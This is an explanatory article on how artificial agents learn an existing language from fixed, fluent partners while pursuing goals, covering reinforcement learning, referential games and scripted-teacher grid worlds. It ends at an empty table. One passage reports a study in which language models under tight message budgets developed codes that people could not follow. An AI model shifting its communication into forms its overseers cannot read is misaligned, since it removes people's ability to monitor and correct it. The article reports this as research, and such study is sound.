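# How artificial agents learn an existing language from agents that already speak it, while pursuing goals in a shared world

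## Agents, rewards and three ways to learn a language

Goal-driven language learning from fluent partners is a way of training artificial agents. A learning agent, whose behaviour changes during training, shares a world with one or more fixed-language agents, which already speak a conventional language such as English and do not change. The learning agent has a goal, such as reaching a certain place, and does better if it can understand its partners or make itself understood. *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning* (Gauthier and Mordatch, 2016) describes the method in general terms. Its simplest case has a parent who speaks and a child that needs help. Researchers have since tried the method with scripted teachers in grid worlds, with people, and with large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue it.

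### A robot, two doors and a battery

An agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. An observation is the information it takes in at a given moment, and a policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. After an action, the agent may receive a reward, which is a number that measures how well things went. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the aim of training as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

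Suppose a robot stands in a hallway between two closed doors, and a coin toss decides which one has a battery behind it. The robot observes the hallway, opens one door, and earns a reward of 1 for the battery or 0 for an empty room. No policy can average more than 0.5, because the hallway looks the same either way. Now suppose a second agent knows where the battery is and truthfully calls out "left" or "right" in English, so the robot's observation includes that word. A policy of opening the named door would earn 1 every time, but the robot does not start out knowing which word refers to which door.

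In supervised learning, the robot learns the connection from recorded examples of what somebody else did. One example might be that after "left", a person opened the left door, and there may be thousands of these. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions more probable. The usual penalty for each example is −log p, where p is the probability that the policy gave to the recorded action. The penalty is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9. This method requires somebody to know the right action beforehand and write it down.

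Reinforcement learning does without the recordings. The robot tries a door, and training makes actions that brought high reward more likely in the same situation. A standard rule for this, REINFORCE, changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | o)

where π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o, R is the reward and α is the step size. In words: find the change that would make the action just taken more probable, and apply it in proportion to the reward. Say the robot hears "left", gives each door a probability of 0.5, happens to open the left one and finds the battery. If the policy keeps one score per door for each word and turns scores into probabilities in the usual exponential way, then with a step size of 1 the left door's probability after "left" rises from 0.5 to 0.73. A second success takes it to 0.82. A wrong guess earns 0 and, under this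 plain version of the rule, changes nothing. Many versions subtract the average reward first, so that failures push a probability down.

The battery in this example is a non-linguistic goal, because an observer who couldn't hear any of the conversation would still know whether the robot had got it. The link that forms between "left" and the left door is an example of grounding, which connects words to what an agent perceives, does or wants outside language. Gauthier and Mordatch connect the two ideas because a world outside language lets researchers judge an agent by something other than its sentences. Grammar does not provide grounding, as Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov showed in 2017. They used statistics from English text to keep their agents' messages fluent, but the agents could still have used "dogs" to refer to cats.

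### Words as actions

So far the robot only listens. Letting it speak as well requires very little change to the framework, because an utterance is another action. In *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*, Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016) treated both a speaker's choice of word and a listener's choice of picture as actions, and trained both with REINFORCE. For a language model, the action is a string of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) made sending a message one of the actions available to their agents, alongside using a tool, and let the agents decide when to send one.

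Learning from reward alone can take many tries. A robot choosing between two doors needs only a few, but a speaker that sends five-word messages from a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 10¹⁵ to choose from, nearly all of them useless, and it can't tell from a reward of 0 which word was wrong. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni kept the search small by allowing a single symbol per message. Another way is to start with an agent that has already practised on examples of the language, so that it begins its search among sensible sentences.

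### One round of a referential game

In a referential game, a speaker describes a target so that a listener can pick it out from other items. In philosophy and game theory, the idea goes back at least to David Lewis's 1969 book on convention. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) uses a version with two photographs at a time.

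The pictures show an apple, a boat and a dog. The speaker sees them with a mark on the boat, which is the target. The listener sees them in another order and without the mark. The speaker can send one of three signals, "ka", "mo" or "ti", but neither agent has been trained and the signals don't mean anything yet. The speaker sends "mo", more or less at random. The listener points at the dog, and both receive a reward of 0. Some rounds later the boat is the target again, the speaker sends "mo" again, and the listener happens to point at the boat. Both receive a reward of 1. The speaker is now more likely to send "mo" for a boat, and the listener is more likely to point at a boat when it receives "mo", so the next success comes sooner.

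A listener that ignored the signals would be right one time in three. This chance level is 1/(n + 1) when there are n wrong pictures (distractors) beside the target. A score of 50% is therefore no better than guessing in a two-picture game, but in a three-picture game it means that some information is getting through.

If each of the three pictures gets its own signal, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible codes. All six earn the full score of 1 in every round as long as the two agents use the same code, so the reward gives them no reason to prefer one over another. This is still true if the signals are the English words "apple", "boat" and "dog", although five of the six codes would confuse an English speaker.

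The game's goal is also only borderline non-linguistic. An observer can check where the listener pointed without knowing the code, but the only thing to achieve in the game is being understood. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish referential games, where communication is the purpose, from settings where it helps with an independent goal, such as getting hold of a valuable object.

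### Three routes to a language

Large language models learn a language by predicting recorded text. Murphy describes this as imitation on a fixed body of text, much of it from the web. The model assigns probabilities to the next token and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual token. Reward is usually introduced only in a second stage of training. One reason Murphy gives for that stage is that people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one.

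In 2016 Lazaridou and colleagues objected that "canned" conversations teach which words go together but leave out what people use words for, which is to coordinate with others and make things happen. Gauthier and Mordatch objected similarly to tasks that score a system against a static dataset. Both papers were written when chatbots were poor, but that no longer supports the objection, since models that began with text prediction now work together on software engineering and web search, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note. The objection still holds in a narrower form, because prediction by itself never tests a sentence by its effect on a listener.

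At the other extreme, agents invent signals together. In emergent communication, as Lazaridou and Baroni define it, the symbols start with no meanings or rules of use, and the agents develop both through play. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni used photographs of 463 kinds of object and gave the speaker 10 or 100 symbols. After training, the listener picked the right one of two pictures in 99 or 100% of test games, compared with 50% by chance. But one of the two speaker designs used only two symbols, however many it had available. In 2018 Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni repeated the game, then showed the trained agents blobs of random noise instead of photographs. The agents did nearly as well. The symbols probably conveyed some comparison of the two images' surface features, and did not mean "dog" or "car".

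Such a code is of little use with people because it fits only the partners who developed it. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that most experiments test agents with the same partners they trained with. Working out afterwards what the signals mean still takes a lot of manual analysis, according to *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026).

Succeeding at a task does not ensure that agents use a language people can understand. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, found that most invented languages earned near-perfect reward but were "decidedly not interpretable". Agents that already know a human language can also develop codes of this kind. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave pairs of language models a rescue task in which one agent saw a fictional alien's symptoms, the other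 had the list of treatments, and every character of a message used up time. The agents kept to English when they had a budget of 2,000 characters, but when they had 150 and could confer between rounds, the stronger models worked out codes that people could not follow.

Teaching the speaker even a fairly small real vocabulary clearly helps people understand it, though the result is well short of conversation. In a further experiment, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni had the speaker spend about half its training on supervised lessons, learning to match 100 ordinary names to pictures, and the other half on the game. They then showed people 298 pairs of pictures, each with the word the speaker had chosen. People picked the intended picture 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Few of these pictures showed anything covered in the naming lessons, so the speaker had to use loosely related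 words, such as "dolphin" for a patch of sea.

When an agent learns an existing language from someone who speaks it, the reward stays the same but the partner is different. In the three-picture example, if the listener knows English and its language is fixed, the six codes no longer earn the same reward. A speaker that uses all three words correctly earns 1 per round on average, one that swaps two of them earns 1/3, and one that gets all three wrong earns 0. Because the listener does not adapt, the speaker can earn the full score only by using English. Van Eecke and Beuls (2020), in *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that agents in simulations of this general type can end up with an artificial language or, when one agent acts as a tutor, a human one. Much the same learning methods work for both kinds of language.

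A fluent partner can supply communicative reward, which the learner gets when the partner understood or did what the learner wanted. It can also supply linguistic input, meaning correct utterances that the learner hears and can imitate. In *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind* (2023), for example, a listener already trained in the language tries to pick the target from several images, and it can also give the speaker the correct caption. Of the 10¹⁵ possible messages, a reward of 0 rules out one, while a single caption gives the speaker the answer for that picture.

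*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents that learned an existing language with teams that invented their own signals. The agents chased prey, gathered resources or found landmarks in simple simulated worlds where each could see only what was near it. The taught teams learned a language that the researchers had written, with words such as "North" for where the prey was, from examples that a rule-based program produced. These teams did better in all five tasks. When the researchers formed new teams from agents that had never trained together, success fell moderately for the taught agents and more for the others. The taught agents also mostly headed the right way when the researchers inserted direction words by hand. The vocabulary was very small and the examples came from outside the game, so the study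 tests the value of a shared language more than that of a fluent companion.

Learning a code that others already use may also be easier than inventing one. In the alien-rescue task, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one member of a practised pair with a newcomer. The newcomer had seen earlier messages and the actions that followed, but none of the discussions in which the pair had agreed on its conventions. Newcomers learned the code from seeing it used, and sometimes asked what a term meant. Weaker models that had never developed their own code could learn one this way.

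The practical difficulty is finding a fluent partner. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni argued in 2016 that a person cannot be present at every step of training, and that a scripted partner only shifts the engineering work from the learner to the teacher. Gauthier and Mordatch were willing to start with scripts in simplified English, or in an artificial language such as a query language, and to bring people in as the learning algorithms improved. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni's objection is weaker now that a trained language model can be the partner, although a partner that keeps learning may itself move away from English, a problem known as language drift.

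## The 2016 proposal of a parent who speaks and a child who needs help

Jon Gauthier developed the idea publicly in 2016, while at OpenAI. In August, in *On "solving language"* (2016), Gauthier complained that colleagues treated language as an item to check off on the way to general artificial intelligence. An October post, *Situated language learning* (2016), listed the conditions for a different kind of training world, and Gauthier's paper with Igor Mordatch turned that list into a short general argument.

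None of the three includes experimental results. Gauthier and Mordatch mention that they had built several versions with scripted partners, but they give no scores. In the October post, Gauthier promised experiments in the next one, but the index of his blog, foldl, lists no such post up to August 2018. The three give reasons for the design, but most of the evidence for or against it comes from other people's work.

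### Five conditions and a rule about asking

Take the robot in the hallway again, with a battery behind one of two closed doors, and suppose that it has wheels but no arm. A second agent can see into both rooms and can turn a doorknob. This arrangement meets the five conditions in *Situated language learning*:

1. The child (here the robot) has a non-linguistic goal.
2. It observes only part of its world and can take only some of the actions that the goal requires.
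3. A parent in the same world speaks a fixed language and cooperates with the child.
4. The parent observes everything and can do things that the child can't.
5. A language channel connects them.

Dropping any of these conditions would change what the child learns. If the child robot could see through doors and open them, it would not need to talk to the parent. A parent with no arm and no better view would have nothing to offer. If the parent's language could change during training, the two might settle on any code that worked, as in emergent communication. If the goal were to produce good English, someone would have to grade it. Gauthier wanted the child to learn language only as a side effect of pursuing its goal, because talking is the most efficient way to reach that goal, or perhaps the only efficient one.

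Those two possibilities lead to quite different training worlds. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) built both kinds in *Asking for Knowledge*, with an oracle (a program that looks up facts) in place of a parent. In one grid world, the agent needs the key to a locked door. It can find the key by searching everywhere, so asking only saves time. In another, some floor tiles are deadly, and the deadly ones change with every game. Stepping on one ends the game, so an agent that never asks can't win reliably. The agent therefore has more reason to ask in the second world, since in the first it can already earn its reward by wandering until it finds the key.

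Gauthier and Mordatch add to the list a rule that the parent helps only when the child prompts it through language. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching the battery earns a reward of 1, each time step subtracts 0.01, and the parent opens the correct door unasked after ten steps. A robot that waits earns 0.90, while one that asks at once and gets the door open one step later earns 0.99. Learning to speak would add only 0.09, and the robot would first have to find the right words by chance, so it would probably just wait. If the parent never acts unasked, the robot can earn the reward only by making a request.

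The rule also affects whether the child practises understanding the language or speaking it. When the second agent simply called out "left" or "right", the robot had to understand English but never had to speak it.

### Understanding as usefulness

The design rests on what Gauthier and Mordatch call a utilitarian definition of understanding, in which an agent understands language only when it can use language productively to accomplish its goals. Success in communicating therefore reduces to success at tasks. The August post had a more ambitious version, in which researchers will have "solved" language when an agent can enter any real environment and make people more productive by interacting with them in words. Gauthier admitted in a footnote that this was centred on humans and might not be quite right.

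A task score depends on the agent's other abilities as well as its language, so a definition of understanding based on that score needs a control. A robot that picks a door at random gets the battery half the time without understanding anything. One remedy is to test the same agent again without the parent's words. If it scores 0.95 with the words and 0.50 without them, the words add 0.45 to its score. It is harder to detect the opposite error, in which a robot understands every word but steers badly, scores low, and is therefore judged not to understand.

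Using a word well can take a lot of knowledge that isn't about words. In an example from *On "solving language"*, Alexa says "BLOOP", a word Bill has never heard, and Bill has to guess which object she means. He picks a cup by luck and learns he was right. In the next round all the objects are new, and Alexa says "BLOOP" again. Bill should now pick the mug, because people drink from mugs as well as cups. This takes a fact about drinking, some reasoning about what a cooperative speaker would mean, and a single earlier example. Gauthier thought the systems of 2016 were far from doing this in general.

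### The parent as part of the environment

The child's problem is much simpler to state when the parent's policy is fixed, because the child can treat the parent's behavior as part of the environment.

Write s for the state of the world, a for the child's action (a movement or an utterance) and b for the parent's action. Write h for the parent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. The parent chooses b with probability π(b | h), and the world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). The child has no control over b, so we can average over it:

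P̃(s′ | s, h, a) = Σ_b π(b | h) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

The parent is no longer a separate decision-maker, so P̃ describes a world with one agent. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, take this step for any number of fixed partners and average the rewards in the same way. (Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with teammates one has never practised with.) *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) reaches a similar result by treating all the teammates as one "meta-agent". The remaining problem is usually called a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a hidden state changes by fixed rules and a single agent sees only part of it.

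Suppose the robot says "left". The parent tries the left door nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing. When the parent tries the door, the lock opens eight times in ten. The door therefore opens with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72. For the robot, saying "left" is equivalent to pressing a button that opens the left door 72% of the time.

The history h has to be part of the hidden state. A parent that has heard "open" may be waiting for "left" or "right", so what happens next in the same hallway can depend on the conversation so far. The full state is the pair (s, h), and each step adds the parent's latest action and observation to h. The rule for how the pair changes stays the same throughout training, which makes the problem stationary. The child doesn't see the whole pair, so in general it needs some memory of what it has said and heard.

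If the parent were also learning, π would change, and the 0.72 would change with it. "Left" might open the left door 72% of the time this week and 30% next week, because the parent had started using the word for something else. The child would have to keep relearning what the word meant. Fixing the parent's policy prevents this and keeps the language English.

However, training fits the child to one particular parent. A robot whose parent responded to "left" may fail to get help from a parent that expects "the left one, please". Villin and colleagues treat each combination of fixed partners as a separate environment, and point out that training on one chosen mix of partners gives guarantees only for that mix. They therefore keep shifting the training towards the partners with whom the agent does worst. In cooperative tasks that included simulated cooking, the resulting agents did better with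 unfamiliar partners than agents trained with copies of themselves.

### Finding the right words by chance

A stationary problem can still be hopelessly hard. Suppose the parent responds to exactly one request of L words, and the child picks each word at random from a vocabulary of V. The chance that it makes the right request is

p = V^−L

and it needs V^L attempts on average. With 10 words and a request of length 2, the chance is 1 in 100, and the robot will usually stumble on the request within a few hundred tries. With 1,000 words and a length of 5 it is 1 in 10¹⁵. At a million attempts per second the average wait would be about 32 years. Until the first success every reward is 0, so plain REINFORCE has nothing to strengthen.

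A parent that accepted 1,000 different phrasings would raise the chance only to 1 in 10¹². After making a correct request, the child may also have to understand an answer and act on it. If the answer calls for two correct moves in a row, with four to choose from each time, a child that moves at random gets both right one time in 16. Its chance of success on the easy problem with 10 words then falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,600. Liu and colleagues count this delay between a good question and its reward among the main obstacles to teaching agents to ask.

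They dealt with the size of the search partly by restricting the language. Every question to their oracle consists of a question word, an adjective and a noun. With 3 question words, 10 adjectives and 20 nouns, for instance, there would be only 600 possible questions. The agent also had to take its adjectives and nouns from the task instruction or from relevant earlier answers, and it earned a bonus for new questions related to the task.

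Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, proposed teaching a learner language in small steps. A scripted Teacher first rewards the Learner for repeating single characters, then words. Later, the Teacher rewards it for repeating a request for help, such as "how to find an apple", and then following the directions given in reply. The Learner writes one character at a time, and they expected it to begin with "character soup". If it chose at random among 30 characters, its chance of typing even the seven characters of "I move." would be about 1 in 22 billion.

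However, rewarding the child for repeating a phrase rewards language itself, and Gauthier and Mordatch wanted the child's reward to come from its goal. In the pure form of their proposal, the child is rewarded only for the battery. This makes the search hardest, and they don't discuss how a child would succeed at it. Letting the child imitate recorded examples is another way to make the search easier, and later work with scripted teachers relied heavily on it.

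### Eggs on a broken table

The world Mikolov and colleagues had in mind contains walls, water and apples, but the Learner perceives them only through text. For example, it types "I look" and the Environment replies that there is an apple. Mikolov and colleagues chose text for practical reasons. Video would have needed a lot of infrastructure, slowed training down, and made it harder to design related tasks and define success. A learner with a single text channel could also talk to people or search the Internet later without any change to its design.

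Gauthier and Mordatch illustrated their objection with a story about an agent in a text-only world. The agent is carrying a box of eggs and has to set it down. It asks whether there is a table nearby, and an all-knowing partner replies that there is one to the left. The agent puts the box on the table, which is missing a leg, and the eggs slide off and break. The agent could have asked about the legs beforehand, but then it should also have asked whether the table was solid and whether it was on fire. In a room with 30 objects and 20 properties that might matter for each, it would have to ask 600 questions before its first move. A picture would show the missing leg without any questions, and the agent could learn from the broken eggs to look at table legs. They also argued that programming a table to tip over and drawing the result is fairly easy, while programming a good description of it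 is much harder.

The story slightly understates what text can convey, since the partner knew about the leg and a helpful one would have mentioned it. But whoever writes the partner would then have to work out beforehand which facts matter for which tasks. Language models can now write such descriptions, which makes the labour argument weaker than it was in 2016, though they may also omit relevant facts like the leg.

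Vision also loses information, although Gauthier and Mordatch call it "lossless". A tablecloth or a bad camera angle would hide the leg, and partial observation is one of the five conditions. A camera does have a real advantage over a description, because what it leaves out depends on where it is pointing rather than on somebody's guess about what is relevant, but the advantage is smaller than the story suggests.

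A goal can also be non-linguistic in a world made only of text. Alongside their grid worlds, Liu and colleagues built a text-only cooking game in which the agent collects ingredients, asks how to cut them, and loses at once if it dices something it should have sliced. A program can check the ingredients without processing the agent's questions. So the argument for goals outside language, which seems sound, doesn't by itself require a world that the child can see. The child needs sight for a narrower purpose, to connect words with how things look and move. For example, a child that has only read about three-legged tables may not recognise one.

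The two camps were closer than they may seem. Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged that their focus on language might hold back skills that people gain by watching the world, and they suggested feeding in images as streams of bits through the same channel as language. Gauthier and Mordatch accepted typed messages instead of recorded speech, and a simulated world instead of a real one, to keep the computing manageable.

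### A child that learns four words

In a later post, *Bridging principles* (2017), Gauthier borrowed an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and an assistant brings that stone. Gauthier argued that meaning has to rest on something outside language, since nobody can fully explain "slab" here without mentioning what the builder and the assistant do.

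The example also shows how the 2016 proposal could go wrong. An assistant that has learned the four calls does its job perfectly and understands everything it needs to by the utilitarian definition, yet it knows almost no English. Likewise, a child that wants batteries will learn the phrases that get it batteries and then stop. If we treat this as a single-agent problem, the child has learned which actions work.

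Researchers can vary the goals until memorised phrases no longer suffice. Ten actions, ten colours and ten kinds of object make 1,000 requests out of 30 words. A child that memorises whole phrases must learn all 1,000, while one that combines words needs only the 30 words and a rule for combining them. Researchers can tell which method a child uses by leaving 100 of the combinations out of training and testing the child on those. Liu and colleagues shuffled names, colours and positions in every game, so remembering where Mary's toy had been didn't help, and they joined up to four tasks into one. Mikolov and colleagues proposed scoring learners on how many unfamiliar tasks they could master in a fixed time, with surprises such as a Teacher that speaks a new language.

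How much this achieves depends on how varied the world is. A house full of objects gives a child a reason to learn words for colours and places, but not the past tense or apologies. Designers would have to think of situations that need those, and then build them. A colleague who read a draft of *On "solving language"* raised the related problem that people also use language to store information, and Gauthier conceded that the situated approach doesn't capture this. An agent might have a goal that requires it to read a manual, but most of what people have written has no connection with any task a designer is likely to set. Next-word prediction has a large advantage here because it can learn from nearly any text.

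### Next-word prediction after ten years

In the August post, Gauthier mocked the idea that dialogue agents would arrive once language models broke through "some perplexity floor". *Situated language learning* likewise argued that nobody should expect cooperation through language to "magically emerge" from better prediction scores.

Perplexity is the standard prediction score, and lower is better. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity is the average −log p penalty over the tokens of a text. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen evenly among four tokens each time.

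The doubt turned out to be a poor forecast. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced a model that had learned from text prediction and could do rudimentary reading comprehension, translation and question answering without training for those tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the many other methods used in modern AI as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text.

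Pachocki also published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that this log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka notes that it doesn't measure task-solving at all, and finds it fascinating how well it still tracks the performance people perceive.

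A weaker version of the doubt, that you can't tell what an agent can do from its prediction score, is much better supported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being nearly three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from post-training (the training that follows prediction) and from the move to models that reason before they answer. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked at reasoning models that anyone can download. At constant perplexity, their scores on a general index of capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models (uncertainty range 35 to 75%).

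Some of that later training looks much like what the 2016 paper proposed. Raschka writes that prediction gives a model knowledge and that post-training gives it access to that knowledge, partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That method rewards an answer for passing a check, regardless of its wording. But it doesn't require a partner, and neither a perplexity score nor a capabilities index measures whether a partner understood a request. Experiments with teammates test that more directly.

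Learning to predict text also solves the search problem that the 2016 proposal left open. Suppose a model trained on text gives each word of the correct five-word request a probability of 0.5. It will produce the whole request one time in 32, compared with one time in 10¹⁵ for a child that speaks at random, so it can start learning from reward almost immediately. This is presumably one reason developers teach models language from text first and train them on goals afterwards. But such a model already speaks English when it meets the parent, so researchers who want to find out whether a goal and a helpful parent can teach a language still have to start with a child that doesn't know one.

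## Scripted teachers in simulated worlds

In 2017 Haonan Yu, Haichao Zhang and Wei Xu, of the Chinese search company Baidu, put a learning agent into a small simulated world called XWORLD. The agent starts with no language, and its teacher is a program that fills in sentence templates. The teacher sets tasks and gives rewards, as in the roadmap by Mikolov and colleagues, but the XWORLD agent sees pictures of its surroundings, so it doesn't have to rely on text.

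### Commands and questions in a grid

XWORLD is a grid of up to 7 by 7 squares, with walls and a few objects such as apples and penguins. In the version used in *A Deep Compositional Framework for Human-like Language Acquisition in Virtual Environment* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2017), each session starts with a command like "Please navigate to the apple." The learner can move up, down, left or right. It earns 1 for reaching the right square, and loses 1 for stepping on a wrong object, 0.2 for hitting a wall and 0.1 for every step. It starts out knowing neither "apple" nor "please", and has only the rewards to learn from when working out which word affects where it should go.

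While the learner walks around, the teacher also asks questions such as "What is the object in the north?" and supplies the one-word answer. The learner is trained on these answers by supervised learning, with the usual loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct word.

Having two tasks let the researchers test whether a word learned in one carries over to the other. They removed 10% of the object words from all commands and questions, so that the learner met those words only as answers. It might hear "watermelon" when the teacher told it what was to the north, but never in a command. The researchers then told it to go to the watermelon. It succeeded in 94.7% of such sessions, compared with 94.6% for the same type of command when they had not removed any words. A network with a simpler way of reading sentences succeeded in 4.1%.

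The transfer depends on how the network represents words. Each word has a list of numbers e, and each square has a list f describing its contents. To answer a question, the network picks a square, computes the match e · f for every word, and gives the word that matches best. To carry out a command, it computes the same e · f between one word and every square. Training on answers makes the numbers for "watermelon" match squares that contain watermelons, so the network can use the same numbers to find a watermelon on the map. When Yu and colleagues gave each word a separate list for each task, overall success on ordinary commands was 6.9%, compared with 89.2% for shared lists after the same amount of training. The transfer therefore comes largely from the designers' built-in assumption that recognising a thing and finding it are the same problem.

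A larger version has 119 object words and over 1.6 million possible sentences. In *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018) held back half of the object words and got 85.2% success on commands that used them, compared with 90.5% in the ordinary setting. With 90% of the words held back, success was about 60%. They also trained a learner on commands alone, but its results varied widely with the random numbers it started from, and its worst runs were about as bad as those of the weakest rival network. They concluded that answering questions teaches the network about parts of sentences, which helps it learn to follow commands even though no question is also a command.

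Commands like "Navigate to the grid between apple and banana please" were a poor test of whether a network understood the nouns. The simpler network of 2017 scored 59.7% on them even with nouns it had never encountered in a command. Usually only one pair of objects had a single square between them, so the network could find that square without using the nouns. Command scores could also understate how much language a network understood. The better network answered nearly every question correctly but failed about 5% of even the simplest commands, mostly because it got stuck behind long walls. It had apparently understood where to go but couldn't plan a route.

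### Imitation and approval together

The XWORLD learner answers with one word from a fixed list. *Listen, Interact and Talk* (Zhang, Yu and Xu, 2017) trains a learner to speak in whole sentences. The learner has one object to its north, south, east and west. The teacher asks a question ("where is apple"), describes something for the learner to repeat, or says nothing, leaving the learner to describe something by itself. The teacher then gives a reward of 1 or −1 and says the correct sentence, adding "yes" or "no" at the start half the time.

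Each exchange therefore provides both linguistic input and a sign of approval, and the training objective has a term for each:

L = L_imitation + L_reinforcement

L_imitation = −Σ_t log p(w_{t+1} | w_1, …, w_t, v)

L_reinforcement = −E[Σ_t γ^t · r_{t+1}]

Here w_t is the teacher's sentence at step t, v is the picture and r is the reward. The discount γ of 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less, and E is an average over what the learner might say. Training minimizes L.

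Suppose there is an apple to the east and the teacher asks "where is apple".

1. A network reads the question and the picture and turns them into a list of numbers, its state.
2. A second network, the controller, adjusts the state.
3. The first network produces a sentence from the adjusted state, one word at a time. Say it comes out as "on the east is cherry".
4. The teacher says "no apple is on the east" and gives a reward of −1.
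5. The imitation term trains the first network to predict the teacher's reply. If the network had given each of the six words a probability of 0.5, the penalty would be about 4.2.
6. The reinforcement term changes the controller so that adjustments like the one it just made become less likely.

The two terms share the first network, which predicts the teacher's sentences and produces the learner's own. The learner therefore improves its speech with every sentence it hears, even when the reward is −1, and never has to find a whole correct sentence by chance. The 2016 proposal left that search problem unsolved.

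The learner needs a controller because it hears only the teacher, and some of the teacher's words, such as "yes" and "no", are wrong coming from a learner. A perfect imitator would therefore give the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues compare pure imitation to talking with a well-trained parrot.

The learner also had to answer questions it had never heard. Some were about familiar objects in directions where the teacher had never discussed them. The learner got 98.3% of these right when trained with both imitation and reinforcement, 75.1% with imitation alone, and 0.0% with reinforcement alone. Others were about objects that the teacher had described during training but never asked about, and the scores were 89.0%, 70.4% and 0.0%. With reinforcement alone, the learner had almost no chance of producing a correct sentence, so its reward could stay at −1 throughout.

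### A new name from a single mention

A year later, the same team's *Interactive Language Acquisition with One-shot Visual Concept Learning through a Conversational Game* (Zhang, Yu and Xu, 2018) introduced a game in which the learner has to find out what things are called. The teacher shows a picture, then asks about it, makes a statement or says nothing. The learner should ask about the object if it doesn't know it, and name it if the teacher has already done so. The learner trained on pictures of 40 kinds of animal. It was then tested, with its parameters fixed, on 16 kinds of fruit and vegetable it had never seen.

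A network with fixed parameters can still learn a new name if it can store the name in memory. This network's memory has ten slots, each pairing features of a picture with a word. When a cherry first appears, nothing in memory resembles it, so the lookup returns a mix of several words with a low confidence score. Given that score, the controller can make the learner ask "what is it". The teacher replies "this is cherry", and the network picks out "cherry" as the important word and stores it with the picture. When the learner next sees a cherry, it retrieves the word with high confidence and can say "this is cherry".

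In the simplest version, where the teacher used one word at a time, the full method succeeded in 97.4% of test sessions, compared with 28.6% for imitation alone and 0.0% for reinforcement alone. The learner trained only by reinforcement settled on saying nothing, and its average reward was −6.0, the score for being wrong in all six steps of a session. The learner trained only by imitation could produce sensible sentences but used them at the wrong moments, for example by answering a question with "what is this". When the teacher used sentences of up to five words and the pictures of each object varied, the full method's success rate was 82.8%.

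Combining the two signals wasn't enough. The 2017 method explored by adding random noise to the adjusted state, and in the new game it succeeded only 32.1% of the time. The 2018 method samples the words directly, so a reward applies to the words the learner said.

The rewards in this game also help explain why the learner asks. A question earns 0.1, a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong reply or silence earns −1. The teacher names the object even if the learner stays silent, so a learner that waits to be told and then answers correctly earns −1 + 1 = 0, while one that asks first earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Without the 0.1 bonus, asking would still be better, by 1 to 0. Without the penalty for silence as well, both would earn 1 and the learner would have no reason to ask. Gauthier and Mordatch wanted a parent that helps only when the child speaks, but this teacher helps either way, so its designers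 penalized silence.

### BabyAI and the cost of a lesson

All of these teachers are programs, so they can repeat themselves for as long as training takes. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built BabyAI, a grid world with 19 levels of increasing difficulty, to measure how much teaching a learner needs. They aimed eventually to put a person in the teacher's place. The learner sees the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it and gets an instruction in Baby Language, a small subset of English, such as "open the yellow door and go to the key behind you", but it never speaks. A program checks whether the learner has carried out the instruction. When training uses reinforcement learning, the learner gets a reward only if it has succeeded, and the reward is larger if it finishes sooner.

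The teacher is a scripted bot that can solve every level. It receives each instruction already broken down into its parts, so it doesn't have to understand Baby Language. It turns these parts into smaller goals, such as finding a key before opening a locked door, and uses only what it could have seen by exploring. The learner imitates the bot's actions, whereas the learner at Baidu imitates its teacher's sentences.

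Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues counted a level as solved once the learner succeeded in 99% of its tasks. They estimated how many demonstrations by the bot, or how many attempts with reinforcement learning, the learner needed to solve a level. On three levels, they also tried an interactive method in which the bot gave new demonstrations only for tasks the learner had failed.

| Task | Demonstrations (thousands) | Interactive demonstrations (thousands) | Reinforcement learning attempts (thousands) |
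|---|---|---|---|
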